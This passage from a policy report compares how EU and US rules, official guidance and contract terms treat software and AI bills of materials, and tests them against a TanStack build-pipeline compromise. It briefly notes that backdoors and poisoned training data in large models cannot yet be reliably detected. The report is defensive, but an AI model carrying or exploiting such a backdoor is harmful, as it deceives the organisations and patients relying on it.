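The Act requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product or could do so, a description that fits a compromised build pipeline well.

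The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercially supplied products, so volunteers who give a library away usually don't have a manufacturer's duties. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it doesn't apply to the referral-ranking software if that software legally counts as a medical device.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of what went into a model. For high-risk systems, Annex IV requires documentation of the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and tests. But *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the Act doesn't require an AIBOM. A provider could put the same information in an ordinary report that software can't search.

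Beyond documentation, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. Since nobody has a reliable way to find backdoors in large models, a provider can show that it took precautions but can't prove that they worked. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

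Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Under the proposal, they would begin by December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Suppliers should therefore check the Act's current text for their deadline, not the 2024 original.

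Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Most models under free licences are exempt from both duties, so the twelve-person company couldn't use these duties to find out how `open-base-model` was trained. It could read only the summary of training data, which the Act requires even exempt developers to publish.

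### The legal standing of official guidance

The minimum elements from CISA and the G7 are not binding by themselves. CISA says its text is not advice on legal compliance. European Commission staff contributed to the text, but according to its disclaimer, it does not interpret EU law or bind the Commission. A manufacturer that fills in all 17 of CISA's fields therefore can't assume it has met the Cyber Resilience Act.

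A contract can make guidance binding. If the hospital's contract requires an SBOM that meets the July 2026 minimum elements, a supplier that omits the hashes without explanation is in breach. Vought's memorandum refers to CISA's August 2025 draft, which the July text replaced, so agencies that follow the memorandum should check which version they cite.

Someone still has to judge whether the list is complete. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* criticises CISA for not providing a way to check this. The criticism is fair, since a supplier could fill in every field for nine components and omit a tenth component entirely. CISA suggests scanning the finished software but doesn't say what result counts as a pass.

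### Why suppliers and buyers don't exchange AIBOMs

Formats and tools for AIBOMs exist, but Friedman and Leiserson argue that what's missing is agreement on what an AIBOM must contain. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years and advises companies on managing supply chain risks, so he writes as an advocate, but the argument explains why both sides hesitate.

A supplier doesn't know which facts a customer will want, so it might spend money on data that turns out to have little use, or do nothing until the rules are clear. Developers of many of the largest commercial models treat their training data as a trade secret, so the origin of the data is often missing for the models that most people use. Buyers struggle to ask for anything meaningful. If ten suppliers send a hospital ten different kinds of AI bill of materials (AIBOM), the hospital needs staff and software to make sense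 of each one.

Friedman and Leiserson don't think the G7 list solves this, because a list of optional fields can't serve as a minimum. They also consider some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently.

The memo proposes first requiring suppliers to know what is in their AI products, answer questions about risks and record what they don't know, none of which needs an agreed format. The payment card industry similarly requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and the outside components in it. Meanwhile, a working group of suppliers, buyers and researchers would agree on the contents of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). Under the memo's model legislation, an official would have 540 days to publish the result and another 180 days to have the purchasing rules changed to require it.

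Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that the first stage is weak because customers wouldn't see the inventory and would have to rely on the supplier's word that it exists and is good enough. Contract and false-claims law can help only if the requirement is clear enough for a court to tell whether the supplier broke it.

Bynum's amendment, from the same month as the memo, uses nearly the same fields for models and datasets and would make them compulsory at once. Friedman and Leiserson advise against fixing such fields in a statute because the technology changes quickly. They would have the official only consider the fields.

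### Contract terms

Buyers don't have to wait for a law. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, written by a law firm for manufacturers, recommends clauses that would also suit the hospital:

- The contract lists what the AIBOM must contain. If the supplier can't reveal something, it offers an alternative, such as a review by an outside security firm.
- The supplier documents where the model came from, how it was trained and tested, and what protects the model and data from tampering.
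- The supplier updates these records whenever it retrains the model or changes important data, and warns the customer before the change reaches a working system.
- The supplier promises that the records are materially accurate and complete, reports compromised components, and accepts an audit if a false record contributes to a failure.
- The supplier obtains the same information from its own suppliers.

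Foley also warns that a supplier's own statement may not be enough for a serious lawsuit or forensic investigation. The hospital should therefore agree with the supplier in advance on how long the supplier keeps the records and who can verify them. A small customer may not get all these terms from a large model developer.

These clauses would give the hospital better records and someone to hold responsible. They don't specify how the supplier must build or release its software, so the hospital would have to add that itself:

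- **Isolated builds.** Each release needs provenance from a builder that meets Build Level 3, backed by an assessor's report on that builder.
- **Approved releases.** Someone other than the person who started a release must inspect and approve it. npm doesn't require a second person, so the hospital would need the supplier's own approval records.
- **Independent rebuilds.** An outside firm rebuilds each release and investigates any mismatch before the hospital installs it. The supplier would have to share its exact build tools and dependencies, because public information is often not enough for a match.

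The approval clause is probably the cheapest of the three for a company of twelve. Rebuilding makes more sense for a few critical components than for everything the hospital installs.

### The TanStack attack under each rule

Most of these rules apply to companies that put libraries like TanStack's in products. They would not have applied to TanStack itself when an attacker used its pipeline on May 11, 2026, because it gives its libraries away. Suppose such a company sells the hospital a staff-scheduling program whose build installed a malicious TanStack version that evening. The table is based on the assumptions that every rule was in force and, for the AI rules, that the program uses AI.

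| Rule | Would the seller have complied that day? | What the rule would have added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US attestation form | Probably, if it described its practices honestly | A signed statement for investigators to test |
| SBOM clause under M-26-05 | Yes, if it could supply an SBOM | The version of the library in each product |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably | A warning to the authorities within 24 hours |
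| AI Act, for a high-risk system | Probably | Documentation of the system and its components |
| Bynum's amendment | Yes, with a complete AIBOM | An updated AIBOM within 48 hours of a request |
| Foley's contract terms | Yes | Notice of the compromised component, and perhaps an audit |

An SBOM would have helped here even if it missed the attacker's extra dependency, because the TanStack package's version number would have matched the published list of malicious releases. A history of source changes would have helped less, because the altered files came from the build cache.

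All the deadlines are also far too long to prevent the theft of credentials, so a warning 24 hours later could only limit what the thief did next. None of the rules in the table specifically requires isolated caches at TanStack or a one-day cooldown at the seller, either of which would have kept the malware out. A cooldown would be easier to put in a contract, because the seller can adopt it without help from the open-source projects it relies on.

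### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of mandates argue that suppliers will not produce good evidence until customers demand it. Friedman and Leiserson point to the history of SBOMs, where an agreed definition helped tools and rules spread. By June 2026 one public tracker listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs. They also consider requirements for bills of materials easy to enforce, because a buyer can check that a list exists and is in the right format, and a component that is in the product but missing from the list can itself be a breach of contract.

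Critics worry that an official may check only the format of a supplier's file, because that is easy, and never look at the product. Vought criticised the old federal policy for putting "compliance over genuine security investments". Application Security Standards' *SBOM Executive Order* describes organisations that collect suppliers' files and assume that their risk has fallen. Trent adds that AI coding tools often add code and dependencies that are missing from traditional SBOMs, so even a diligent supplier may provide an incomplete list.

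Neither side has measured how a mandate affects attacks. Vought correctly called the old process "unproven" but offered no evidence that separate policies for each agency would work better. The supporters' argument that a mandate speeds up response is stronger than any claim that it prevents attacks, because precise and accurate records help trace affected releases even when they could not have revealed the attack.

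A mandate could reward fast tracing directly. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) reports that Friedman treats knowing what is inside software as only the beginning. The hospital could hold a drill in which it names one version of an obscure package and times how long the supplier takes to list every release that contained it. If the hospital chose a package that its own scan had already found in the product, a wrong answer would also reveal a gap in the supplier's records.
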